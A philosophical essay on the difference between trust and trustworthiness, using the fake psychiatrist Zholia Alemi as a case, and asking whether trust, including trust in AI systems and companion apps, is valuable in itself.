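# Should Trust in AI Depend on Trustworthiness or on Its Appearance?

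## What do trust, reliance and trustworthiness mean?

Trust is an attitude towards someone you depend on, such as a doctor, a friend or a stranger who gives you directions. Trustworthiness is a property of the person you depend on. Philosophers developed both ideas mainly for dealings between two people, and the newer debate about trust in artificial intelligence (AI) takes most of its vocabulary from that work. People blur the two words in everyday speech, since they usually hope that those they trust deserve it. But how much people trust someone can differ greatly from how trustworthy that person is, as it did in a British fraud case.

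In 1995 Zholia Alemi applied to the General Medical Council, which keeps the United Kingdom's register of doctors, with a forged University of Auckland degree certificate and a forged letter of verification. The letter misspelt "verify", according to BBC News' *Fake psychiatrist Zholia Alemi who forged medical degree jailed*, but the Council registered her. She worked for over 20 years as a psychiatrist in public hospitals in England, Wales and Scotland, with the power to detain patients against their will. She never qualified as a doctor. The Crown Prosecution Service, in *Fake doctor has been ordered to pay back £406,624 to the NHS*, says she dropped out of her course after the first year, while Owen (2024), in *'Cunning' fake doctor fails to have convictions overturned*, reports that she finished a degree in human biology and then failed the first two years of medicine. In 2018 a court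 convicted her of trying to forge an elderly patient's will. Phil Coleman, a local newspaper reporter, then telephoned New Zealand and found out about the forged degree, and in 2023 a judge in Manchester sent her to prison for seven years.

Durán and Pozzi write in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (2025) that it is "very likely" her patients trusted her as a competent professional, and knowing that she had not been to medical school would have changed their minds. But she was just as unqualified before Coleman's telephone calls as after them. Trust was the patients' attitude and depended on what they knew about her, while her lack of trustworthiness did not depend on their knowledge.

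Because the attitude and the property can vary separately, there are four combinations.

| | B is trustworthy | B is not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| A trusts B | A patient trusts a qualified, honest and careful psychiatrist | Most of Alemi's patients, very likely |
| A does not trust B | A listener doubts a truthful speaker because of her race or sex | Darren Lowe, a patient who reported his doubts about Alemi |

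Alemi was treating Lowe for depression in 2008 when he raised concerns about her with health officials. According to his wife's account in The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, Alemi responded by calling him psychotic and attributing his complaints to the psychosis. Anyone who believed Alemi would have had reason to doubt Lowe, even though he was right. Durán and Pozzi connect this kind of failure to trust someone who deserves it with the philosopher Miranda Fricker's work on prejudice and credibility.

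Apparent trustworthiness is how trustworthy someone seems to an observer, whether or not that impression is accurate. Alemi had a great deal of it. Her name was on the register, she held consultant posts, and hospitals kept employing her. People use observable features like these, which philosophers and psychologists call cues, to infer trustworthiness they cannot see. After Alemi was exposed, the General Medical Council checked 3,117 other doctors who had registered by the same Commonwealth route and still held licences, and its *Who have we worked with to address issues arising from this case?* records that all their primary medical degrees were genuine. A patient who looked up any of these honest doctors in the register would have found the same cue as a patient who looked up Alemi.

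Her lawyers even used this appearance as a defence at her trial. According to Democrat Online's *Bogus psychiatrist who treated hundreds of patients in Scotland loses appeal* (2024), they pointed to the 20 years in which nobody had found her out as evidence that she was proficient. Those years are mainly evidence that she was good at passing for a psychiatrist, although a long record is often a good cue. When a member of the public asked whether she had harmed patients, the Scottish Government replied in *Information regarding review of services provided by fraudulent medical psychiatrist* (2026) that searches had found no definitive or reliable record of it. But officials had planned an internal report on the question and never produced one, so the missing record counts for little. Even if she had somehow acquired a psychiatrist's skills, she would still have been deceiving her patients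 and employers about her training.

### Relying without trusting

Much of what people say about trust is true of reliance, which is weaker. Most of the literature uses the philosopher Richard Holton's definition, in which to rely on something happening is to plan on the supposition that it will. People can do this without being certain. They rely on alarm clocks, chairs and the weather, and they can rely on one another in the same way.

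The standard account of how trust differs from reliance comes from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the paper that brought trust into modern moral philosophy. Baier noticed that people often still rely on others they no longer trust. After somebody has poisoned food at the local shop, its customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, and may count on new security guards to frighten off poisoners. They used to trust their fellow shoppers, and now they rely on those shoppers' fear of the guards. Baier wrote that when things go wrong, those who trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular daily habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them but not let them down, because he had never taken on the job of telling them the time.

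Alemi's position in 1995 fits the weaker notion. She relied on the Council not to read her letter closely. If a clerk had questioned the misspelling, her plan would have failed, but she would have had little reason to call it a betrayal.

Many later philosophers treat vulnerability to betrayal as what sets trust apart, but *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* objects that they have dropped Baier's middle term, being let down. The objection seems right, since a friend who forgets to water someone's plants has let them down but hardly betrayed them. Even with the middle term restored, the test handles some cases badly. Parents sometimes leave a teenager in charge of the house while half expecting trouble, hoping that the responsibility will make the child more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* treats it as a probable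 exception, because parents who foresaw the trouble are not well placed to feel betrayed by it. Still, Baier's contrast has held up as a rough guide to ordinary cases, and almost every later account tries to explain it.

Trust also makes the person who trusts vulnerable. Baier first defines it as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Checking up on people is therefore hard to reconcile with trusting them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of someone who trusts a friend to drive the car straight home, then secretly follows the whole way. Some precautions seem harmless, such as buying extra insurance before lending a car to a teenager, but nobody has said exactly when monitoring someone begins to displace trust.

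Trust usually involves a particular task. The common formula is "A trusts B to do X". Baier preferred "A trusts B with valued thing C", which makes clear that B has some discretion in looking after C and can overstep it. In her example, a babysitter who repaints the nursery purple, with the best of intentions, has acted in an untrustworthy way as a babysitter. Trustworthiness is also relative to a task. An excellent physician may be unable to fix a car engine, and a patient could perhaps have been right to trust Alemi to turn up on time. A minority of philosophers think that the plain "A trusts B" is more basic. Paul Faulkner argues this on the grounds that infants trust their mothers without any particular task in mind. The question is open, but the version with a task is more exact for doctors and for most dealings with machines.

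### What trust adds to reliance

Most philosophers agree that trust is reliance plus something else, and that to trust B to do X, A must count on B to be both competent and willing to do it. They disagree about what B's motive must be. On the least demanding view, any motive will do, and trusting someone is just judging that the risk of relying on them is low. A drawback of this view is that it counts Kant's neighbours as trusting him, when they only relied on his regular walks to tell the time.

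Russell Hardin argues that A trusts B when A can reasonably expect B to treat A's interests as part of her own because she wants their relationship to continue. He calls this "encapsulated interest". The account works well for trade and for dealings among people who know little about each other beyond what each stands to gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. An employer treats the women who work for him well, and wants to keep them, because he enjoys having sexual fantasies about them. He looks after enough of their interests to satisfy Hardin's definition, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they learned his reason.

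For Baier, the missing element is good will. When A trusts B, A relies on B's good will towards A, not on B's habits or fears. In a 1996 paper, Karen Jones described trust as optimism about the other person's good will and competence, together with the expectation that the thought "she is counting on me" will move that person to act. This expectation explains why trust can be a burden, since people may well mind being counted on, though few mind being thought kind. Jones also wrote in that paper that people can only rely on machinery but can trust agents, "natural or artificial", which leaves open whether an AI system could be trusted or only relied on.

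Good will is hard to define. People seem to trust strangers without supposing that the strangers feel any warmth towards them. But if "good will" also covers conscientiousness and common decency, it becomes, as Jones herself later complained, a "meaningless catchall" for any decent motive. She gave up the idea, and her later view, in Maria Banu's summary, is that a trustworthy person is competent in the matter at hand and acts because the other person is counting on her.

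Holton raised a different problem for Baier's account in 1994, using the example of a confidence trickster who tells a householder a sad story and asks her for money. The trickster confidently relies on her good will towards him, as Baier's account requires, but he does not trust her. If she refuses, he loses only his time. Zac Cogley proposes that the truster must also believe that the other person owes them good will, which the trickster does not believe about the householder.

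Holton distinguishes trust from mere reliance by the stance of the person who trusts. People are ready to feel resentment or gratitude for what other people do to them, but they do not take this stance towards things. On Holton's view, to trust someone is to rely on them while taking this stance, and so to be ready to feel betrayed if they fail. The trickster does not trust his victim, because he relies on him much as he would rely on a faulty lock.

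Katherine Hawley leaves motives out of her account of trust. She holds that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet that commitment. She imagines a colleague who always brings too much lunch to work because he misjudges quantities, and someone else who eats the leftovers. The second person relies on the first but has no claim on him. If the two have got into the habit of eating together, and he has described what he will bring tomorrow, he has something like a commitment and owes an apology if he forgets. Distrust, on this account, is believing that someone has a commitment but declining to rely on them to meet it. Neither trust nor distrust applies to much of life, because there is often no commitment, and it makes no sense to distrust a colleague for failing to bring a lunch he never promised.

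These theories disagree about real cases. A doctor who dislikes her patients but treats them properly because it is her job would meet Hawley's standard but not Baier's. The choice between the theories matters even more for an AI system, because nobody can say whether it has motives at all.

Philosophers also disagree about whether trust is a kind of belief. If trusting a colleague to return a laptop means believing that she will return it, then evidence about her bears on that trust just as it would on any other belief. The parents of the teenager are a problem for this view, because they seem to trust without believing. Jones holds that the core of trust is a hopeful feeling, which need not come with a belief. Her view risks counting too much as trust. Someone who lends £100 to a relative who never repays, and hopes for the best, is optimistic, but it is strange to say that he trusts the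 relative.

Perhaps no single definition of trust covers every use of the word. Thomas Simpson (2023), in *Trust*, compares the search for "the" attitude of trust to the hunting of the snark, because speakers stretch a root notion to fit new settings. He thinks it more useful to ask why trust matters and what reasons should guide it. This is persuasive about the word, but the attitude of trust is still distinct from the property of trustworthiness, since people can hold any of the attitudes they call trust toward someone who does not deserve it.

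### Justified trust and well-placed trust

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses of "warranted" trust, neither of which guarantees the other. Trust is justified when it is rational, for instance because the person trusting has good evidence. It is well placed (the encyclopedia's term is "well-grounded") when the trusted party is in fact trustworthy.

The hospitals that employed Alemi show how trust can be justified and still misplaced. They went by her registration and did not examine her degree themselves. The Scottish Government says health boards were entitled to treat a valid registration as sufficient evidence of a right to practise medicine. That seems fair, since a register would be of little use if employers had to check behind it for every doctor. The Council's trust in her was both misplaced and unjustified. The judge called Alemi's documents "clearly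 false", and the Council has since described its own checks as inadequate.

The other doctors who came in by the same route may be an example of the remaining case, in which trust is well placed but not justified. The Council has told reporters that documents did not get rigorous checks in the 1990s. If it examined other applicants' papers as loosely as it examined Alemi's, then it was right about 3,117 doctors without having done the checks it needed to be sure of any one of them. The fact that nearly all applicants were honest could not have justified its trust at the time, because the Council learned this only when it went back and checked, more than 20 years after it had let Alemi in. A simpler example is a patient who trusts a psychiatrist purely for his soothing voice, when the psychiatrist also happens to be very good.

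Neither patients nor users of AI systems can inspect trustworthiness directly, so they have to go by cues. Suppose A trusts an AI system to do X because it seems competent, honest and caring. Is that trust right only if the system is in fact trustworthy with regard to X and A's reasons for trusting it bear on whether it is trustworthy? Or can the appearance of trustworthiness be enough, either because observers have nothing else to go on or because the trust is good for A or good in itself?

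## Is trust between people good in itself?

Trust is useful, but it is harder to say whether it has any value apart from its uses, and philosophers have written little about this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy devotes one paragraph to the idea. It suggests that trust may be worthwhile in itself because it is a sign of respect, but calls this suggestion speculative. The question is difficult partly because "good in itself" and "intrinsic value" each have several meanings.

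### Three senses of intrinsic value

The strictest sense of "good in itself" comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who held early in the twentieth century that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its own nature. It follows that two things that are exactly alike have the same intrinsic value, whatever their history and surroundings.

Other philosophers use "good in itself" to mean valuable as an end, or having "final value". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts money, which people want for what it buys, with happiness, which they arguably want for its own sake. Final value can depend on more than a thing's nature. A widow may treasure her husband's ring for its own sake and refuse to swap it for a perfect copy. The copy has the same nature as the ring, so the ring's value to her must depend partly on its history.

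A thing can also be valuable as part of a larger good. The viola line of a string quartet may be dull on its own, but the quartet is worse without it. The viola line is part of the performance, whereas rehearsals help to make the performance good.

These senses give different answers about Alemi's patients. If trust is good by its nature, a patient's trust in her was as good as equally strong trust in a real psychiatrist. If trust is good as an end, its value might still depend on whether the psychiatrist was real. And if trust is good as part of something larger, such as a friendship, it may be worth very little without the rest.

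### Getting things done, showing respect and being friends

In *The Value of Trust*, the opening chapter of his book, Simpson (2023) gives the fullest recent account of why trust matters. He starts with its usefulness, calling trust an "agency multiplier" because people who trust others learn more and get more done than they could alone. Trust also often works better than threats or tricks. A threat stops working once the victim finds a way out, and it requires paying someone to stand guard, which is unnecessary when a person takes another's trust as a reason to be trustworthy.

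Simpson also cites decades of surveys that ask whether most people can be trusted. Those who say yes tend to be healthier and happier and live longer, and countries with many such people tend to have stronger growth and less corruption. These are correlations, and people who live among honest neighbours have better reason to say yes. One of the studies he cites found that too much trust lowers a person's income, which fits his view that trust helps people do more only if they trust the right people.

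Simpson argues that usefulness is not all that matters in choosing between trusting people and threatening them. Authoritarian regimes and abusive relationships can last a long time, so force sometimes works better than trust would. Even then, he says, whoever chooses force treats the other person as a tool, and something of value is lost.

This argument is weaker than it looks because it compares trust only with threats, deception and other ways of wronging people. The loss might just be the wrong done to someone, rather than the absence of trust. The comparison leaves out cases like that of Kant's neighbours, who relied on his walks without trusting him or wronging him.

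Another of Simpson's examples avoids the problem. A traveller asks a woman the way to the station, and she gives him sincere and accurate directions. He thanks her, then asks the person beside her the same question. He has insulted her by not trusting her, though he has not threatened or deceived her. In Simpson's view, trusting someone means treating her as a person who can choose freely and keep her commitments, and usually also letting her see that you are treating her this way.

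Many people seem to feel some pressure to trust even strangers. In *Trust Versus Rationality*, Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer draw on experiments with economic games to suggest that people trust partly because they believe they should, and that they think less about gain and loss. This is evidence about why people trust, but it does not settle whether trust is good in itself, since people can feel obliged to do things that have no such value.

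Simpson's last kind of value belongs to relationships. Suppose Aisha trusts Brett to collect her children from school. Her trust shows him respect, but they need not be close. In what Simpson calls a trusting relationship, Aisha simply trusts Brett, he trusts her in return, and each cares how the other's life goes. Their trust is then part of the friendship itself.

### What the egoist cannot have

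Simpson supports this with an argument about an egoist, someone who ultimately acts only for her own good. She can see that trust is useful, because she cannot do everything herself and often gets better results by taking people at their word than by bullying them. Since trust expresses respect, she can also feign esteem for people to get them to cooperate. But she cannot have a trusting friendship, because part of the good of such a friendship is caring about the friend for the friend's own sake. Simpson concludes that an account of trust's value is incomplete if an egoist could accept all of it.

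Someone who thinks trust is merely useful can fairly reply that the egoist lacks care rather than trust, since she may trust her accountant completely. In *Rational Faith*, Dormandy distinguishes relationships of faith, in which both parties value the relationship intrinsically, from relationships of trust. If she is right, people can trust each other without valuing their relationship for its own sake, as many patients and doctors probably do. The egoist argument does show that caring about people matters in a way the egoist misses. To show the same about trust, Simpson would need a case where care is present and only trust is missing.

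### Trusting without much evidence

Some of the most admired acts of trust go well beyond the evidence, and they seem to be the best support for the idea that trust is good in itself. In Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, Bishop Myriel takes in Jean Valjean, a destitute former convict, who steals his silver in the night. When the police bring Valjean back, Myriel tells them there was no theft and gives him the candlesticks as well. He then reminds Valjean of a promise he never made, to use the silver to become an honest man. Simpson points out that Myriel is trusting Valjean both to accept the promise as his own and to keep it.

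In Holton's less dramatic example, a shopkeeper learns that her new employee has a conviction for petty theft and has to decide whether to let him work the till. His record is a reason not to, but if every employer reasons like that, he will never get back into ordinary life, so she decides to trust him. *The Practical Rationality of Trust* treats this as a possible case of real trust, not just reliance, because she trusts him to be honest and shows it by leaving him in charge of the money.

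Both acts are admirable, but mostly for what they might bring about. Myriel hopes to save a man from a life of crime, and the shopkeeper wants her employee to have a place in society. H. J. N. Horsburgh, who wrote about such cases in 1960, thought people have a general duty to trust one another, though other considerations can override it. He based this duty on the effects of distrust, which he thought discourages people greatly.

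Victoria McGeer, in *Trust, hope and empowerment* (2008), goes further than Horsburgh. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she regards trust that goes beyond the evidence as the more substantial kind. When someone trusts in this hopeful way, the person trusted may start to see himself as the truster does and try to live up to that view. If he is likely to respond like that, the trust is rational even though his record does not support it. That would explain why the shopkeeper is not being foolish, but it makes her trust depend on a prediction about how he will react. If she knew that he would steal no matter what she did, McGeer's reason would no longer apply.

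Pamela Hieronymi argues that people can fairly complain of not being fully trusted when others trust them only for the good it might do. Morin-Martel (2026), in *Full-Blooded Trust as a Respectful Attitude*, finds a related fault in the therapeutic trust of parents who leave a teenager in charge of the house. In one example, Omar tells his daughter Sarah that he trusts her not to throw a party, although he does not believe she will behave. His words work only if Sarah thinks he has a higher opinion of her than he does, which makes them slightly manipulative. Morin-Martel concludes that nearly all the moral value of Omar's trust comes from the trustworthiness it may produce later.

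Dorothea Casaubon's trust in the young doctor Lydgate is harder to explain by its results. Plausible rumours have spread that he has taken a bribe. Her friends want to wait until he can clear himself, but she refuses. McGeer takes this as a central example of trust. If friendship partly consists of trust, Dorothea would lose some of the friendship as soon as she suspended judgement, whatever happened afterwards.

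However, in *Middlemarch*, Eliot gives Dorothea some evidence for trusting Lydgate. Dorothea asks whether the others would not like to be the one person who believed in his innocence, and immediately adds that "there is a man's character beforehand to speak for him". This is reasonable evidence, since Lydgate has advised her in trouble and treated her when she was ill. The clergyman Farebrother, who likes Lydgate, answers that character can change and become diseased, as bodies do. "Then it may be rescued and healed," says Dorothea, and she proposes to ask Lydgate for the truth so that she can help him. Within a few lines she has moved from saying that he is innocent to saying that he would be worth helping even if he were guilty. The second thought is generous, but a person could act on it without trusting him.

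### Two friendships that feel the same

These cases are hard to judge because so much depends on how they turn out, so it helps to compare two with the same results. Suppose Ruth and Helen have each had a close friend for thirty years. Ruth's friend Martin is devoted to her. Helen's friend Paul despises her and has kept up the friendship because he expects to inherit her house. He never lets it show. He remembers her birthdays, gives her good advice and sits with her in hospital, just as Martin does for Ruth. Both women die still trusting their friends.

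Helen got real company, advice and comfort in hospital from Paul, and her own affection was sincere. But most people would say that Ruth had something Helen lacked, and that Helen would agree if she knew the facts. Helen believed that Paul cared about her, and he didn't. If a trusting friendship includes care on both sides, as Simpson says, then she did not have a friendship with Paul, although she thought for thirty years that she did. Baier proposed a moral test that separates the two cases in the same way. A trust relationship fails the test if it would break down once one party knew what the other was relying on to keep it going. Helen's relationship with Paul fails because he was relying on her not knowing that he didn't care about her.

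One reading of the comparison is that trust is good in itself only when it is well placed. The Stanford Encyclopedia comes close to this view. It suggests that trust has intrinsic worth as a sign of respect so long as the trust is "justified", because otherwise the respect would be misplaced. But justified trust can still be misplaced, as the hospitals' trust in Alemi was. Helen's trust in Paul rested on thirty years of good conduct, yet her respect for him was misplaced. The encyclopedia's reason therefore supports a stricter condition, that the other person must actually be trustworthy.

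The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a different argument for a similar conclusion. On one theory, trust succeeds only if the other person does what they were trusted to do. When it succeeds because the truster is good at trusting, it is an achievement, like an archer's skilful hit. If achievements are worth having for their own sake, so is trust of this kind. The claim about achievements is the weak point. Some philosophers accept it even for trivial and evil achievements, but it is hard to see why a burglar's skilful choice of an accomplice would be worth having for its own sake. If only some achievements have this value, someone has to show that good trusting is among them, which the encyclopedia calls an open problem.

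Other philosophers think that some of trust's value survives betrayal. Whether it does depends on which kind of respect trust expresses. Morin-Martel borrows a distinction between two kinds from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Appraisal respect is a good opinion of someone's character, and it can be mistaken. Recognition respect is what people owe every moral agent, whatever their character, which is why a court must give even a guilty defendant a fair hearing. Marc Cohen holds that trust is intrinsically valuable because it treats the other person as an agent who can be moved by commitments to others. Paul is such an agent, though a bad one. If Cohen is right, Helen's trust showed Paul respect he was owed, and learning that he was untrustworthy would not change that.

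But nobody thinks people owe trust to everyone, although they do owe everyone recognition respect. Farebrother still treated Lydgate as a moral agent when he advised waiting. Morin-Martel adds that trust can even come without recognition respect. For example, a man trusts his sister to look after their ageing parents because he thinks women are naturally kind and patient, and it never occurs to him to ask whether she wants to. He thinks well of her but hardly treats her as someone with plans of her own.

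Morin-Martel therefore argues that trust is valuable because it involves appraisal respect, which is present whenever people trust someone because they believe that person is trustworthy. This belief gives the trust some moral value even if other things outweigh it. Morin-Martel says appraisal respect matters because people need others' good opinion in order to respect themselves. That seems true, but it is a benefit to the person trusted, so it is closer to an instrumental value than the paper's term "inherent" suggests. It also does little for Helen, whose good opinion may only have helped Paul to think well of himself. Her openness towards him was to her credit, but it would be odd to offer her that as compensation for the friendship.

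The remaining view is that trust is valuable only because it is useful. Its defenders can agree that Ruth was better off than Helen, but they will attribute the difference entirely to the two men, since both women trusted in exactly the same way. On their view, Martin's care was worth having for its own sake, and Ruth's trust was worth having because it let her enjoy that care. This is a good reply, and we cannot answer it by comparing Ruth and Helen, because their cases differ only in whether the friend cared.

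A third woman, Grace, provides the case missing from the egoist argument. Her friend Simon cares about her as much as Martin cares about Ruth, but she has never trusted him. She checks his stories and tells him nothing he could use against her. Suppose none of this troubles her, and Simon helps her just as much as he would if she trusted him. She still seems to have less of a friendship than Ruth has, because she doesn't trust Simon. Someone who thinks trust is merely useful could insist that Grace has lost nothing, since in this example she is no less happy and gets no less help. But it seems more plausible that trust is part of what makes a friendship worth having.

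If so, trust between friends is good in the way the viola line is good. Its value depends on the rest of the friendship, which is why Helen's trust did not give her what Ruth had. This supports Simpson's view of friendship, but it does not apply to many other relationships. People trust bus drivers, plumbers and psychiatrists mainly to get something done, and such trust has little value if the other person cannot do it. Alemi's patients may have felt calmer because they believed in her, and they treated her with the courtesy owed to anyone. But they wanted psychiatric care from a qualified doctor, and their trust could not give them that.

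## Can trust in an artificial agent be good in itself?

People mostly trust AI systems the way they trust bus drivers and plumbers. They want a route, a translation or a diagnosis, and their trust benefits them if the system gets it right. In *Technology and the Value of Trust*, the philosopher John Danaher (2021) thinks it makes sense to talk of trusting technology, but that this trust has a different value from trust in people. When he asks what makes trust valuable, he usually thinks of people, such as his partner and neighbours, not of things. He also thinks that most policies for "trustworthy" technology aim to make trust unnecessary.

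### When a machine takes the place of a person

Danaher and Sætra (2022), in *Technology and moral change*, say that trust has two kinds of value. It is useful, and it signals respect for another person's honesty, competence and standing as an equal, which they count as intrinsic value. A reliable machine can supply the usefulness without the respect. They imagine a visitor to a foreign city who cannot find her hotel. Without a phone, she has to decide whether to trust a tour guide or a fellow tourist. With one, she follows the map, which is faster and spares her an awkward conversation. She reaches the hotel either way, but with the phone she relies on a machine instead of trusting a person.

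Unlike Simpson's traveller, she has not slighted anybody, because she never asks anyone the way. She has only missed a chance to show a stranger a little respect, and one missed chance hardly matters. Danaher and Sætra worry about what happens when people miss most such chances.

They think people might also come to trust one another less. Patients have always known that surgeons make mistakes, but the best surgeon in town was still the best option they had. If a robot operated better than any surgeon, patients might become reluctant to trust even the best human surgeon, including when no robot was available. Software that claims to detect lies could also reduce trust, whether or not it worked, as long as people believed in it. And people who spend much of their time with robots may begin to see each other as machines, and judge their friends only by the standards they would apply to an appliance.

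On the other hand, trust in people could come to mean more as it became rarer. Someone who asks a friend for advice when a better-informed system is available shows the friend more respect than she would have before such systems existed. Danaher and Sætra describe how each of these changes could happen, and admit that much of this is speculative. Their worry also assumes that a person cannot show a machine the respect she would have shown a stranger. If she could, she could move her trust from people to machines without losing that value.

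### Is there anyone to respect?

For Simpson, trust involves respect for someone who can choose freely, respond to reasons and keep her commitments. A trusting friendship also requires her to be able to accept the trust, be moved by it and trust in return. A garbage compressor can do none of these things, and few people would call it honest because it crushes garbage as expected.

A social robot is a harder case. Danaher and Sætra imagine one that talks fluently, keeps its word and seems to want what is best for its owner. In other work, they have defended opposite views of such robots. Danaher holds that if a robot looks and acts benevolent, it probably is, so people can have a trusting relationship with it. Sætra holds that the robot is an instrument of its makers and lacks the autonomy and motives that real benevolence needs. In his view, its complexity hides the fact that it is no different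 in principle from the garbage compressor.

Danaher's view is more favourable to robots, but he treats a robot's behaviour as evidence of benevolence and does not claim that the appearance of benevolence is valuable in itself. If a robot behaved benevolently but had no good will, his argument would give its owner no reason to value her trust in it.

Current AI systems have some of what Simpson asks for, since they can follow an argument, decline a request and stick to a plan through a long task. But respecting a person also means recognising that she has a life of her own and could object to how others treat her. Nobody has shown that this is true of any AI system, and researchers disagree about whether it could be.

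Morin-Martel's account of trust suggests that a good opinion of someone may be enough to make trust good in itself, because good opinions support people's self-respect. A user can have a good opinion of a chatbot's honesty, but that opinion does nothing for the chatbot unless it has self-respect.

Other writers try to establish the moral standing of AI systems without first settling what goes on inside them. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a relational framework, in which standing depends on how people and machines deal with each other, and notes that some users of companion apps describe their relationships as emotionally real. This may be a reason to treat such systems with some care. It would not show that trust in them has the value of trust in a person, because a being can have full moral standing, as a newborn baby does, without being able to honour someone's trust.

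The Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Asymmetrical Friend* argues the opposite, that an AI system is by nature a means to its user's satisfaction. It points out that people would risk their lives to save a friend from a burning building but would never do so for an AI. That is probably right about most people today. But it is evidence of what they believe about AI systems, and they might feel differently if they came to think an AI system could suffer.

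### "I'm counting on you"

In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Pepijn Al argues that trust helps people cope with the vulnerability of depending on one another, because it can motivate the person they depend on. A trustworthy friend keeps a secret partly because someone has trusted her with it. But a driver's confidence in her car does not make it less likely to break down, and a viewer's trust does not improve YouTube's recommendations. Pepijn Al concludes that people can rely on current AI systems but not trust them, and that they should direct their trust, and their blame when things go wrong, at the developers and the organisations that use the systems, who can respond to both.

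He thinks people can trust a dog or a hospital as well as another person, since the dog and the hospital's staff can respond to being trusted. He says that a hospital whose staff were indifferent to their patients' trust could not be trustworthy, however perfect its care, though many patients would be satisfied with that care. If responsiveness is what matters, a machine that responded to trust could qualify too.

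Chatbots are a harder case for him than cars, because typing "I'm counting on you" can change a chatbot's reply, while saying it to a car changes nothing. But an automated telephone line may also put a caller through faster if she says "emergency", and nobody thinks it is responding to her need. To respond as a friend does, a chatbot would have to treat the user's dependence on it as a reason to do what she is counting on it to do, and its replies alone do not show whether it does.

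It is also doubtful whether a system can accept trust. Simpson describes trust as an open invitation that the other person can accept or decline, and accepting it commits her. A companion app can display the words "I'll always be here for you", but it is unclear who, if anyone, has made a promise. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026) calls this "normative hollowing". The conversation leads the user to commit herself, but no agent in it bears the obligations that would normally follow. The company that runs the app might bear some, but the user doesn't think she is talking to the company.

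### Trusting and distrusting things

Some philosophers deny that only agents can be trusted. C. Thi Nguyen holds that to trust something is to rely on it without questioning whether it will fail, so people can trust a rope or the ground. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, compares accounts like this one with accounts that limit trust to agents, and finds neither clearly better. One problem for Nguyen's account is that it counts Kant's neighbours as trusting him as soon as they relied on his walks without thinking about it. The narrower accounts offer little help to someone deciding whether to use a device warily or build her life around it.

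Viehoff also replies to Pepijn Al and others who fear that talk of trusting AI makes people gullible and lets companies escape blame. If AI systems are not the kind of thing people can trust, he says, then people cannot distrust them either and can only decide not to rely on them. Viehoff thinks this is too weak an attitude towards technology that is hard to understand, comes from large companies and may be hard to avoid using, and that people need to be able to keep their distance from it and get angry with it. Open distrust might also push designers to do better, much as a parent's trust can push a teenager to behave.

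This is a good reason to keep using the word "distrust" for machines, but people could get much of the same benefit by distrusting the company. Viehoff says that someone who feels betrayed by the engineer who designed her phone was trusting the engineer, not the phone. The same reasoning should apply to distrust. His argument is also about which concept of trust would be most useful, and he does not think the matter is settled. Even if everyone adopted the wider concept and agreed that people can trust chatbots, that trust might still be valuable only for its effects.

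However, one of Viehoff's examples suggests how trust in a thing could be worth more than that. He mentions a violinist whose bow fails during a concert. Until then she is not thinking about the bow at all, and this unthinking trust is arguably part of playing well, not just a means to it. Someone absorbed in writing or research with an AI system may trust it in the same way. If the work is worth doing for its own sake, her trust, as part of doing it well, may share that value, even though she has no more of a relationship with the system than the violinist has with her bow.

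Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, thinks that both sides leave out something moral. Philosophers who say people merely rely on AI group it with shelves and thermostats. Those who widen the concept of trust risk making it so broad that it covers shelves too. Donati's example is a driverless car that swerves and hits one pedestrian rather than another. Its passengers have handed it a decision that people used to make, which differs from expecting a shelf to hold books. She concludes that trust comes in degrees and that artificial agents probably lie somewhere between people and objects, but leaves the details for later work.

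Part of the difference she describes is just in what can go wrong, since a badly built bridge can kill people too. Donati considers a similar objection about landmines and replies that an autonomous weapon, unlike a mine, assesses the situation before it attacks. That is a good reason to demand more of the weapon's designers than making sure it goes off when it is supposed to. But it does not show that there is anyone in the weapon or the car to respect. A system could make many life-and-death decisions without being able to accept anyone's trust, so we cannot judge how close it is to being a person by how serious its decisions are.

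### Could a system trust its user?

Simpson observes that someone who says "I love you" hopes to hear "And I love you!" in reply. He thinks trust between friends invites trust in return in the same way. Trusting someone to replace a tyre is different, because the fitting response is to replace the tyre, and it would be odd to expect her to ask for the same favour back. Unlike a friend, then, a system that only does jobs for people doesn't need to trust them.

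In a weak sense, AI systems already rely on their users. If a user says she is a nurse, a chatbot may answer as though she were one. But trusting someone also means being vulnerable to them, and it is hard to say what a chatbot has at stake. If the user was lying, she may get a useless answer and the company may get a complaint. *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, from the Institute for Ethics in AI, reports that the philosophers Fröding and Peterson think AI systems will not be capable of reciprocity in the near future and can offer only "as-if friendships". Some defenders of friendship with machines accept that it may be one-sided, according to Lott and Hasselberger (2025). Affection between people is often one-sided too, but a trusting relationship in Simpson's sense needs trust on both sides.

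A future system might do better. Weijers and Munn (2022), in *Human-AI friendship*, note that even Elder, who rejects today's robots as friends, accepts that an android like Data from *Star Trek* could be one, because he can value things in the right way. If engineers built a system like Data that cared about its friends and had something to lose by trusting them, a person's trust in it could be good in the way Ruth's trust in Martin was. Simpson's requirements concern what a trusted party can do, whatever it is made of.

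### A companion that only seems to care

Suppose Nadia has talked to a companion app every evening for three years. It remembers her sister's name, asks how her job interviews went and tells her that it cares about her. Suppose also that nothing in the system cares about anything. The conversations have helped her sleep better and be braver with people at work. But it is not obvious that her trust in the app has any value beyond these effects.

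The philosopher Valerie Tiberius thinks companion chatbots can be fun, give useful advice and help some people practise conversation. But they cannot care about anyone, at least for now, so the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?* describes them as "not good for their own sake". Nadia's case fits this description well.

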